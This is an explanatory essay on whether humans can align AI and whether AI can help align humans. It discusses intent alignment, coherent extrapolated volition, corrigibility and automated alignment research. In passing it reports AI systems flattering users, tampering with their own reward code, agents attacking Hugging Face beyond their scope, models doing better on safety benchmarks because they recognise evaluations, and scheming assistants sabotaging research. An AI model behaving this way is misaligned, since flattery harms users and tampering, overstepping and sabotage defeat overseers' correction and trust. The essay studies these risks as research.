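# Can Humans Solve AI Alignment, and Can AI Solve Human Alignment?

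## The two questions and what each one means

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as the people responsible for it intend, including where they cannot check its work. In 2022, a short post on an online forum paired the question "Can humans solve AI alignment?" with "Can AI solve human alignment?", using a joke format that presents the first as stale and the second as exciting. The post introduced *Artificial Moral Advisors*, a paper in which Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) at the University of Edinburgh examined proposals for AI systems designed to improve people's moral decisions or moral reasoning. They were far less hopeful than the post. They argued that the proposal they examined most closely is based on a mistaken assumption that each person has one stable set of values that a machine could store and apply.

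The word "alignment" does different work in the two questions, and in the question about people it has at least three meanings.

### AI alignment

In 1960, before the term "AI alignment" was in use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should be sure it is the purpose they really want. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI risks, adds that an aligned system keeps doing what people want as it becomes more capable.

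Suppose a company trains a chat assistant to earn high ratings from its users. A woman shows the assistant her plan for a café and asks whether it is sound. The plan leaves out a rent increase that will make the business fail. The assistant praises the plan, she gives it a high rating, and a year later she has lost her savings. The assistant did what its training rewarded. The company had used ratings as a stand-in for usefulness, but she gave a high rating to advice that wasn't useful. Researchers call this specification gaming. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), drawing on earlier work, defines it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designers had in mind.

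Flattery is a mild case, but it may lead to more serious ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI systems were trained in settings that rewarded small tricks, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Those systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change the function that scored them.

Better instructions would not remove every failure. If the café assistant's training examples all came from users with good plans, "say what is true" and "say what pleases" would have earned the same ratings, and the assistant might learn either. The DeepMind document calls it goal misgeneralisation when several goals fit the training data and the system pursues the wrong one after conditions change. Checking that the system works is a separate task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research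 Priorities* (2026) has separate sections in one chapter on defining a system's purpose, building the system, and assessing whether it works as specified.

### Intentions and values

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a deliberately narrow definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), calling an AI system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. A human assistant who mistakenly books a window seat for an employer who prefers the aisle is still trying to do what she wants. Likewise, an AI system can make mistakes and still be intent aligned. The definition covers the system's aims but not its knowledge or skill, so a system can be intent aligned without knowing all human values, or even all of its operator's.

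That narrowness makes the problem easier to state and perhaps easier to solve, but it also means that an intent-aligned system will try to help an operator who wants to defraud pensioners. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, divides the larger problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. Engineers could solve the technical part without settling which values to encode.

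"What people want" also covers several different targets. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) lists six: instructions, intentions, preferences, informed desires, interests and values. For example, a man who has promised himself to stop gambling might tell a banking assistant to move his rent money to a betting account. An assistant aligned with his instructions would move the money, as would one aligned with his intention at that moment or with the preference his past behaviour reveals. An assistant aligned with his informed desires, meaning what he would want if he were rational and well informed, would not move it, and neither would one aligned with his interests, meaning what is objectively best for him. An assistant aligned with values would consider what he morally ought to do, by his own standards or his society's, including what he owes to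 other people, such as the children who live in the flat.

His considered values, the ones he would keep after good information and reflection, are closest to the informed desires on this list, but they are hard to observe. Shen and colleagues point out that researchers who want informed desires must apply a corrective filter to the preferences they see, and somebody has to choose that filter. Much current training works from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. In a research brief, IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, stresses that the targets remain distinct and serve different purposes. High user ratings are therefore weak evidence that a system serves users' considered values.

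### Human alignment

In its most personal sense, human alignment means that someone acts on her own considered values. A surgeon who believes on reflection that her children matter more than her next promotion, but keeps volunteering for weekend shifts, is misaligned in this sense. She would be aligned if she regularly spent her weekends in ways she later endorsed, whether or not anyone else approved.

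Even this modest sense is hard to pin down. Liu and colleagues review psychological evidence that people hold several competing values and rebuild their priorities from one situation to the next. They consider some of this flexibility useful because people have to respond to new situations. On their account, people are never free of bias, so they can never enter their "true" values into a machine. Considered values may still exist, but a single questionnaire cannot capture them, and a helper that holds a person to last year's answers may be enforcing values she no longer holds.

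Human alignment can also mean that people agree enough to act together. For example, the residents of a valley might disagree about a reservoir because farmers want the water, other families would lose their homes, and a third group cares about a rare marsh. They would succeed if they found a plan that each group can accept and will keep to when the burdens arrive, even if they never share one another's values. Gabriel sets a similar aim for AI, looking for principles that treat people fairly and win wide support despite their differences. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) finds a later version of that approach more plausible than the search for one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process.

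Progress on personal alignment can make agreement harder. A resident who thinks hard about the marsh may find that she will not trade it for anything. Großmann similarly argues that individually aligned machines can still form a harmful collective.

The most ambitious sense is moral improvement by some independent standard. Imagine a landlord who refuses foreign tenants. The policy reflects his considered values and his neighbours all agree with it, yet most moral theories condemn it. Liu and colleagues distinguish a narrow kind of moral enhancement, in which a person chooses or acts better than he otherwise would, from a broad kind, in which his motives or character improve. The landlord would improve in the narrow sense if he let the flat to the next suitable applicant, and in the broad sense if he stopped seeing foreigners as lesser people.

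Anyone who claims such a success has to say whose standard it meets. Liu and colleagues connect this with the ancient problem of the criterion: to tell good moral advice from bad, a person must already know what good moral advice is, and if he knows that, he has little need of the advice. The problem is less serious than it seems, because people often recognise a good argument that they could not have produced. It is most serious for moral improvement. The surgeon can judge her own weekends and the valley can see whether its plan holds, but the landlord starts out rejecting the standard by which his change would count as progress. As a practical aim, human value alignment therefore usually means bringing people's actions into line with their considered values (the personal sense) or bringing their values into workable agreement (the collective sense).

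### Who does the work

The two questions differ both in who is to do the aligning and in whose values or conduct are to change.

| Who does the work | Aligning AI systems | Aligning people |
|---|---|---|
| People | "Can humans solve AI alignment?" in its literal form: researchers specify, train and test systems unaided | Neither question: schools, courts, mediators and elections already do this |
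| AI systems | AI agents do the alignment research with little human direction | "Can AI solve human alignment?" in its literal form: an AI system tells a person what to do, or sets terms for a divided group |
| Both | "Can humans solve AI alignment?" with AI help: people set the aims and judge the results, and AI agents do much of the research | "Can AI solve human alignment?" with people deciding: an AI system supplies facts, objections and possible compromises |

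The literal forms of the two questions are the extremes, and most serious proposals belong in the bottom row. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has argued for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. On the human side, too, most proposals leave the final decision with the person.

The two columns are asymmetrical. Researchers aligning an AI system can write down what they intend beforehand and compare the system's behaviour with it. But an AI system that helps to align people influences the same people whose values supply the standard. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the general hazard that an AI system's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, an assistant that helps a man decide how much he owes his ageing parents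 might, over a year of conversations, persuade him that he owes them little, and its advice would then look excellent to him because he would be judging it by his new view.

### People adapting to AI

"Bidirectional human-AI alignment" sounds similar but is a different idea. Shen and colleagues selected 411 publications from 34,213 dated January 2019 to January 2024, and a team of 13 researchers from several disciplines coded them by topic. They concluded that the field mostly treated alignment as a static, one-way process in which developers fit AI systems to human aims, and that it neglected what happens to both people and AI systems over long use. They made this case in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

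In the familiar direction of their framework, people train, steer and customise AI systems to their specifications. The other direction, which they call "aligning humans to AI", covers research on how people learn to understand and criticise AI systems, how far they should trust them, how they divide work with them, and how society responds. A radiologist who discovers that her software misses a certain kind of fracture, and starts checking scans for it herself, has adapted well in this sense without changing her values.

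So adaptation may leave values unchanged, and it can also go wrong. A benefits clerk who never questions the software because his day runs more smoothly that way has also adapted to it. Shen and colleagues want people to keep the ability to criticise, and Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, likewise hope that people will "critically engage with and evolve alongside" AI systems. Even if both hopes are met, people may not come closer to their considered values or to one another.

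An experiment in *Co-Alignment* (2025) shows how far the measures can diverge. A method in which both partners adapted succeeded in 85.5 per cent of trials on a shared navigation task, against 70.3 per cent for methods in which only the AI adapted. The "human" partners were software surrogates and success meant completing the task, so the result is about coordination and does not show whether a real person would have approved, on reflection, of the habits she picked up. The researchers acknowledge that the proper limits of AI influence on human thinking remain an open question.

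### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can yet run experiments on a superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, so part of the case on both questions rests on argument. Some of this argument is mathematical. Großmann cites work by Agarwal (2026) on deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. For simple feed-forward neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. For architectures that can in principle run any program, no method can solve every case, efficiently or not. Agarwal also shows that a finite set of observations cannot in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results. They count against a universal certificate of alignment, but people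 might still verify a particular, restricted system, and the proofs don't show how likely an untested system is to fail.

Experiments with AI agents can measure how well current systems do on tasks researchers know how to score. They are less informative about research whose quality is hard to judge, and systems may behave differently when tested. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures and found that the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A good safety score may therefore partly reflect a model's familiarity with evaluations.

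Studies of people can show that participants chose differently after talking to an AI system, or that two opposing groups moved closer to agreement. To call either change an improvement, researchers must set a standard before the conversation. Otherwise, whatever the participants end up believing will count as a success. A change of mind that survives a month and a few good objections is also better evidence of considered values than an answer given right after the conversation.

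Laboratory records describe how AI systems behave outside controlled experiments. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated and classed the attack as a misalignment incident. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from harm alone, since an aligned system can cause an accident and a misaligned one can happen to do no damage. In this case there was better evidence, because one agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope", noted that its peers were doing it anyway, and proposed to continue. A record like that can establish that a failure occurred, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions on which agents had a similar opportunity and stopped.

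Forecasts depend most heavily on their assumptions. In an interview that Hadshar quotes, one researcher said that arguments about misalignment extrapolate from how AI systems generalise, which is "notoriously hard to do". Forecasting when AI systems will be able to do useful alignment research also requires extrapolating their abilities and putting a date on the result.

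## Whether one problem must be solved before the other

If each problem needed a complete solution to the other first, neither would ever be solved. It may seem that people who disagree about what they want must settle their differences before anyone can align an AI system with them, but perhaps they cannot settle differences on that scale without help from an aligned AI system. The important question is how much of each problem must be solved before work on the other can begin.

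### The argument that people must agree first

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made the case for human agreement in a forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). He noticed that alignment researchers tend to picture either a single user, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, or the whole of humanity, and to skip the groups in between. For example, a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease cannot please all five all the time.

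1. An AI system is aligned with a group only if it acts on the group's collective interests.
2. Above the level of the individual, every human group has members whose interests partly conflict.
3. No single agent can carry out the collective interests of such a group, except in pure coordination problems such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.
4. So no AI system can be aligned with humanity in general while people are unaligned with one another.
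5. People must therefore reach agreement before anyone can align AI with humanity.

The fifth line goes further than the post, which claims only that alignment with "humans in general" would be very hard. Miller came close to it, though, when a reader suggested that full AI safety requires resolving conflict between all beings and he answered that this was exactly his worry.

The third premise is too strong. Suppose two countries fish the same sea. Each gains 3 if both limit their catch and 1 if neither does. If only one limits its catch, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. Their interests conflict because each would like to fish freely while the other keeps the limit. But both prefer 3 to 1, so an agent with the power to enforce the limit could serve them both. Alignment with a group need not mean giving every member everything it wants, which no agent could do here.

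Nearly everyone would welcome many of the same improvements. Almost nobody thinks a woman dying of cancer should be left to die, and an AI system can find a cure without first resolving the dispute about abortion. Miller replied that agreement shrinks once an issue becomes political. Some people, he said, regard death as natural and good, and might call a machine that ended ageing evil. He also granted that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft. Both observations seem right. People can agree about the cure and still fight over who pays for it and who gets the first thousand doses, so a system that designs the drug needs far less human agreement than one that distributes it.

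This reply refutes the claim that no useful alignment is possible before people agree. It is less reassuring about a system with power over whole societies, because such a system would have to take sides where people disagree. Miller feared that whoever controlled its design, training and feedback would end up controlling everyone else.

### Leaving most value questions for later

Christiano defined intent alignment narrowly partly to separate the two problems. In 2018 he argued that many of the value questions were much less urgent than getting a system to try to do the right thing, and would probably need quite different techniques. An assistant who does not know whether her employer prefers apples or oranges can ask him, if the answer matters enough to interrupt him. On a larger scale, a well-motivated AI system might recognize that it should help people understand their values and avoid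 drastic, irreversible acts until they do.

Some value questions still come up early. Christiano conceded that the phrase "what the operator wants" needs clarifying before anyone can build a system around it. The definition also assumes there is an operator. Miller objected that in most real uses, choosing who may give the system feedback amounts to choosing who controls that part of the world. Intent alignment doesn't settle who that should be, but engineers can learn how to make a system follow one person's intentions while lawyers and voters argue about whose intentions it should follow. They have to reach some answer before the system gains much power, though a constitution or a contract might be enough, and neither requires a complete theory of human values.

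How comfortable this is depends on which step is harder. One view is that aligning a system with a single person is much harder than extending the method to groups. Miller thought the extension was harder, and pointed out that recommendation engines already learn individual preferences fairly well. That is weak evidence, because predicting which film someone will watch is very different from making an autonomous system pursue that person's intentions when they can't check what it does.

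Wei Dai doubted that the value questions could be postponed. He argued that it is easy to see that one ought to help people understand their values, but much harder to help them do it. He also asked how a system could avoid "irreversible" or "high-impact" acts before it knew what people cared about. For example, draining a reservoir brings back the dry valley but not the rare plants that grew there, so whether this reverses the damage depends on whether the plants matter. A system that is unsure about a few of its operator's values can avoid acts that affect them, but if it is unsure about nearly all of them, it cannot tell which acts to avoid. Postponement therefore works only if the system starts with a rough grasp of ordinary human concerns.

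### Giving an AI system a procedure for finding values

Another proposal is to give a powerful AI system a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "indirect normativity", as a response to the problem that "we may not know what we truly want". *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes it as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. The approach is attractive because, as Bostrom wrote in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. That qualification matters because, if people settle some moral questions by deciding them, greater intelligence will not find the answers in advance.

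The best-known procedure comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. He extends the idea to what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred also plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. If he would be horrified by the plan once the hatred faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

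The procedure then looks for agreement between different people's volitions. It considers how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves were likely to value cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that would be a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but hardly a reason to fill everyone's life with them. Before he finished the document, he had begun to doubt that these weighting rules belonged in the starting procedure. He wanted that procedure to be able to rewrite itself, so that humanity could replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

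He was clear that it could not start from nothing. It needs four inputs:

- knowledge of people's minds, perhaps complete readings of their brains or at least approximate models of how they think;
- facts about the world, such as which box holds the diamond;
- a starting population, which for Yudkowsky was everyone alive, leaving the result to decide whether chimpanzees should count later;
- a definition of extrapolation precise enough for engineers to build.

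The system's builders must already trust it at several points. They have to trust that its model of Fred is accurate, and that it is predicting his reflection without steering it. They also rely on it to stop, call a programmer or shut down when its predictions become too uncertain or contradictory, as Yudkowsky required. They cannot simply check the result against their own opinions, because the extrapolated people are supposed to know better. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an American of 1800, shown the country in 2000, might have vetoed it in horror at interracial marriage. Yudkowsky left open whether a finished theory would need such a judge.

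In Yudkowsky's scheme, people must still solve the technical problem of AI alignment before the AI system works out what humanity would want. He ranked the choice of goal as only middling in difficulty, and thought it much harder to design a goal framework that would not wipe out the human species. People don't need to share values beforehand, but someone has to choose the procedure and others have to tolerate the choice.

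Yudkowsky looked for a procedure that enemies could accept by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared ruining the future, and he resolved to follow that advice himself. Miller answered that companies and states will build AI systems for profit or geopolitical advantage and have nothing to gain from such altruism. Yudkowsky's procedure does not solve this incentive problem.

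The starting choice may also have permanent effects. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points, and he accepted this so long as people ended up somewhere good to live. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* is more wary of hoping for moral convergence at all. It proposes many AI systems, each trained on what its trainer believes after "reflective equilibrium", a philosophical practice of adjusting moral intuitions and principles until they fit together. People would not have to agree beforehand, but a cruel person can hold consistent principles. The systems would also still have to get along with one another, so Miller's problem would recur among them.

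### How help with reflection can distort it

Dai worried that human judgement about values could fail even if the technical work succeeded and an AI system sincerely tried to help people reflect. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and a carefully chosen input can fool them completely. Dai saw no reason to expect human judgement to be free of the same weaknesses, which in people he called "human safety problems". An AI system might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer pleasures much harder to refuse than today's video games. It might also, at a person's own request, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

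If a woman asks her AI assistant whether she owes anything to strangers in distant countries, it could draft a thousand arguments and show her the one she is least likely to reject. Some arguments are hard for her to reject because they are sound, and others because they exploit a blind spot. A search that selects for her agreement will pick up both kinds, even if nobody intends to manipulate her.

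One response is that people's values change anyway, and an aligned system would respect people's preferences about how their values change. Dai thought this assumed too much about ethics. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, not just to develop in ways they like. If there are moral truths, a system could respect everyone's preferences about change and still lead them all into error. The response is stronger if the aim is for people to live by their considered values, but it still doesn't help the woman with the thousand arguments, who would much prefer to be moved only by good ones but cannot tell which they are.

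Christiano asked for a positive argument that the danger was large, and sketched one himself. He suggested that human values might be so sensitive to their surroundings that an unfamiliar environment could, within a generation, change them enough to lose half the value of the future. He offered that figure as an illustration, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement.

Dai worries that AI could spoil sound values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider whether our values were sound to begin with. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are similarly unjustified because natural selection shaped them, and it favoured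 whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

Some philosophers apply the debunking argument to all moral values. An engineer who accepted that version would have no defensible values to put into a machine. Indirect normativity, which means telling the machine to follow whatever moral theory is true, would not help her. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction is itself a value judgement, open to the same suspicion. They also regard this broad version as arguably the least plausible, since an argument that would discredit so many beliefs at once may itself deserve rejection. Yet even an unsound debunking argument could matter, because an AI system might accept it and change its values in response.

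Narrower versions, which target for example retribution or the habit of ranking human interests above those of other animals, are more useful. If one of them is right, an AI system that faithfully served present preferences would help entrench a mistake. That is a reason to keep a system's values open to correction and to reflect before giving it powers that are hard to take back, but not to delay learning how to make the system follow instructions.

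### Why people may have to stay in the loop

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) objects to the way engineers replace values with measurable stand-ins. One of her examples is an American health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care to identify those most in need of early treatment. Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker, so their costs understated their illness, and the algorithm missed more than half of those it should have flagged. Chang proposes building systems that work with values directly, use separate algorithms for different kinds of choice, and bring people in when a choice is genuinely hard.

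Chang has long argued that two options can be "on a par", where neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Suppose a nurse is choosing between a job near her parents and a research post abroad. If the jobs were equal, an extra ten pounds a month for one of them would decide it, but it doesn't. On Chang's view, more information may not decide it either. The nurse can commit to one life, and her commitment gives her a new reason to prefer it. If an AI system chose for her, it would take over the part of the decision that was hers to make.

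This limits extrapolation less than it first appears to, because Yudkowsky also wanted his procedure to leave options open wherever humanity's future depended on decisions it had not yet made. The two disagree about choices that a machine could predict. If the machine knew that the nurse would go abroad, Yudkowsky's procedure could count that as part of her volition, but on Chang's account, predicting that she will commit to going does not mean she has committed. Chang's proposal also has a practical weakness, since it requires some way to sort hard choices from easy ones, and a system that mistakes a hard choice for an easy one will make it without asking.

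Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell gave a different reason for paying attention to people in 2019. They argued that AI safety needs social scientists because alignment methods that learn from human answers depend on how real people reason and where they go wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute now makes a broader case. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system and overseeing its work. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise to verify an answer.

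*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also discusses the hazard that Großmann calls performative target shift.

All of this requires researchers to know how people judge, but it doesn't require people to agree before alignment work can start. For example, a laboratory can learn that tired reviewers overrate confident answers, and correct for it, without making the reviewers wiser or bringing their politics closer together. Better tools might also ease some of the five bottlenecks, but Chang's reason would still apply even if the tools were perfect, because it concerns who has the standing to decide.

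### Starting with something good enough

If each problem needs some progress on the other, people might make that progress in a loop. They build a roughly aligned AI system, it helps them notice its mistakes and understand their own aims, and they use what they learn to build a better one.

Christiano made the fullest case for such a loop on the machine side. His argument rests on corrigible AI systems, which, among other things, help people find out whether they built the system correctly, fix its errons, and keep effective control of it. Such a system doesn't need to know its overseer's preferences in detail. It only has to predict some easy ones, such as that she wants the off switch to work and does not want to be deceived. Even if it understands her other preferences only roughly, it can tell that she would like the next version to understand them better. Christiano therefore expected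 small errors to shrink from one generation to the next. He compared the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble to one side tends to bring the walker back to the middle.

The comparison holds only if the system really cares about being corrected. Christiano himself stressed that a system that cooperates only because it currently shares its overseer's goals may turn against her as soon as the goals diverge slightly. The two kinds of system are hard to tell apart in training because nobody can reliably measure the motive behind an action. Critics have also pointed out that an overseer could prefer every step in a long sequence to the one before it and still end up with a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was weaker than people and behave quite differently once it was stronger. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance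 that corrigibility is a clean concept, one that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

Human disagreement causes a further difficulty. Suppose two hostile countries ask an AI system to enforce a treaty between them. If either country can correct the system at will, it can break the treaty. The system would have to answer to something like a court, so the countries would need enough collective human alignment to agree on that court before they could use AI this way.

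As a toy model, let *e* be the combined error in the AI system and in people's use of it, and suppose that each round of mutual correction turns *e* into 2*e*². Repeated correction then reduces the error only if it starts below 1/2.

| Starting error | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 2.15 |

The new error is 2*e* times the old one, so it shrinks when *e* is below 0.5 and grows when it is above. Two projects that start fairly close together on either side of 0.5 end up far apart, even though both follow the same rule and are trying to improve. The threshold depends on the multiplier. With 3*e*² instead of 2*e*², it drops to about 0.33, and the project that started at 0.4 also gets worse.

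This example illustrates the condition but is not evidence that it holds. The rule is invented, and real corrections might follow one with no threshold. For instance, correction would work from any starting point if every round removed a tenth of the error, and from none if every round added a tenth. Nobody knows how to measure *e* for an actual system and its users, or which rule *e* follows.

People may notice fewer errors over time because the system has improved, or because it has taught them to overlook its errors. To tell which, they would need a check that the system had not influenced, such as problems with known answers that had never been given to it, or judgements people recorded before they began to rely on it.

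## The case for having AI systems do alignment research, and its critics

The first AI system in a loop of mutual correction can be specialized. Jan Leike's alignment MVP, which he proposed in 2022 while at OpenAI, mainly has to be good at alignment research.

Leike thought that people can solve only a small share of the problems that exist, and that a permanent solution to alignment may lie outside that share. Building an AI research assistant is a more modest aim, because it wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster and try many things at once. Leike also found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, so a researcher might ask the assistant for a hundred ideas and keep the best. He thought the assistant would not need to be fully aligned, since it could work without access to the open internet and would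 be useful even if it shared only some of its knowledge.

That August, OpenAI published its own version of the plan, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes three kinds of training. The first, which OpenAI was already using, trains models on human feedback. People preferred one such model, InstructGPT, to an ordinary language model a hundred times larger. The extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing needed to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But feedback helps only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, so the second kind trains models to help people judge. OpenAI found that people spotted 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments. The third would train AI systems to do alignment research, until human researchers spent most of their time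 reviewing it. The next year OpenAI turned this idea into a research programme, which Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

Leike and his colleagues also listed ways the plan might fail. The most serious was that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned. In that case, people would have to solve most of the problem before AI could help.

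### Carlsmith's argument for the assisted path

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the plan more carefully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He defined an alignment MVP as an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, a higher standard than Leike's. He compared an unaided path, on which people alone work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, with an assisted path, on which they build an alignment MVP first.

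1. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, and some weaker systems would count too.
2. The weaker systems are no harder to align, so building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
3. If people can build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they can therefore build an alignment MVP.
4. An alignment MVP does alignment research safely and at least as well as people do, so people who could have finished the job without one can also finish it with one.
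5. The assisted path is therefore open whenever the unaided path is, and it may be open when the unaided path is closed.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they may establish very little. If the weakest useful assistant is nearly as hard to align as a superintelligence, it is still "no harder" to build, but humans must do almost all the work before it can help. This possibility worried OpenAI. Carlsmith considers it unlikely because he expects a superintelligence to pose many difficulties that an assistant doesn't.

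The fourth step depends on the word "safely". An alignment MVP is safe by definition, but a real team has only some evidence about whether its system is one. A team that wrongly believes it has an alignment MVP may be worse off than a team that knows it has none, because the mistaken team will act on its system's results.

The second half of the conclusion holds only if the assistant is better than people in some way. Carlsmith notes that an assistant that is only faster than the top experts speeds up their work but gives them no new ability. If there is a deadline, the speed-up may determine whether they finish in time.

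Even if people can build an AI assistant to help solve alignment, doing so may not be the better choice, because it may use up time and add danger. Suppose people working alone need ten more years. If they spend *B* years building an assistant that then makes the work *s* times as fast, the total is *B* + 10/*s* years, so they save time only if *B* is less than 10(1 − 1/*s*). An assistant that makes the work five times as fast is worth up to eight years of building, while one that makes it a quarter faster is worth only two. This calculation slightly understates the case for building the assistant, because some of what people learn along the way would also help with the larger problem.

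Suppose the unaided path has a 50 per cent chance of success and the assisted path a 60 per cent chance, provided nothing goes wrong with the assistant. If the assistant carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the assisted path succeeds 54 per cent of the time and is still the better choice. At a 20 per cent risk, it succeeds 48 per cent of the time and is worse. These numbers are invented, and part of the risk would exist anyway, because companies are building very capable systems for other reasons. But the choice depends on the size of the risk, so the argument from open paths is not enough to decide it.

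Carlsmith thinks that doing alignment research with AI help is probably quicker and more likely to succeed than doing it without. He points out that people expect AI systems to take over more and more of the work of making AI more capable, and that nobody expects human researchers to build a superintelligence by hand. He sees no reason to assume that alignment work must be different. He also wants people to stay involved. They could let the research run, read it as it came out and step in if they found a problem in time.

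### What the assisted path requires

Carlsmith sorts the ways the plan could fail by whether people ever obtain an alignment MVP and, if they don't, what stopped them. Each type of failure implies a requirement for the plan to succeed.

| Requirement | How the plan fails without it |
|---|---|
| Ability | No available system can do research at the level of the top experts |
| Output that people can evaluate | People reward work that flatters or cheats them, or cannot tell what to make of it |
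| No scheming | The system works against the people who use it |
| Data | There are too few examples of good research, and too few experts to give feedback |
| Effort | Nobody does the tedious work of fitting the system to the task |
| Time and computing power | The assistant exists, but does too little research before more dangerous systems arrive |
| A problem that such research can solve | No amount of work at the level of the top experts is enough |

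Whether AI systems will be able to do alignment research may be the least of these worries. Carlsmith expects any AI system that could take control from people to be able to do top-level alignment research too, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. But a system might take control first and learn to align its successors later, which weakens this argument.

An assistant that falls short of his standard could still speed up alignment research. In the discussion under Josh Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), one commenter guessed that cheap, fast AI systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but with no interesting ideas of their own, might make safety work five to ten times as fast. Another doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work. Even if AI systems did their part instantly, they would have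 to take over at least 80 per cent of a project to make it five times as fast, and at least 90 per cent to make it ten times as fast, because people would still do the rest at their old speed.

Carlsmith focuses mostly on evaluation. People can judge a piece of work directly or judge the process that produced it, and usually they do both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

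How well people can evaluate research also depends on its subject. Some research can be measured by a single score, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Much of science has no such score, but researchers can repeat an experiment or check a proof, and over time they tend to agree. Carlsmith puts a good deal of alignment research in this group. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements often last. Some alignment research is also conceptual, including work on dangers that nobody can test for yet.

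Carlsmith's plan is to automate the research that people can test, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he called this a "one-two punch". For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. If they could, the method they used to question the model might also help people judge work on alignment. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances. But he concedes that the argument that such a system is safe would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. People would therefore need some skill at the hardest kind of evaluation before they had the assistant meant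 to help with it. Reviewers may also miss errors that nobody intended.

A scheming assistant might sabotage its research or withhold good work it could have done. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He thought the first AI systems able to do top-level research might not scheme either, if they came soon and resembled those models.

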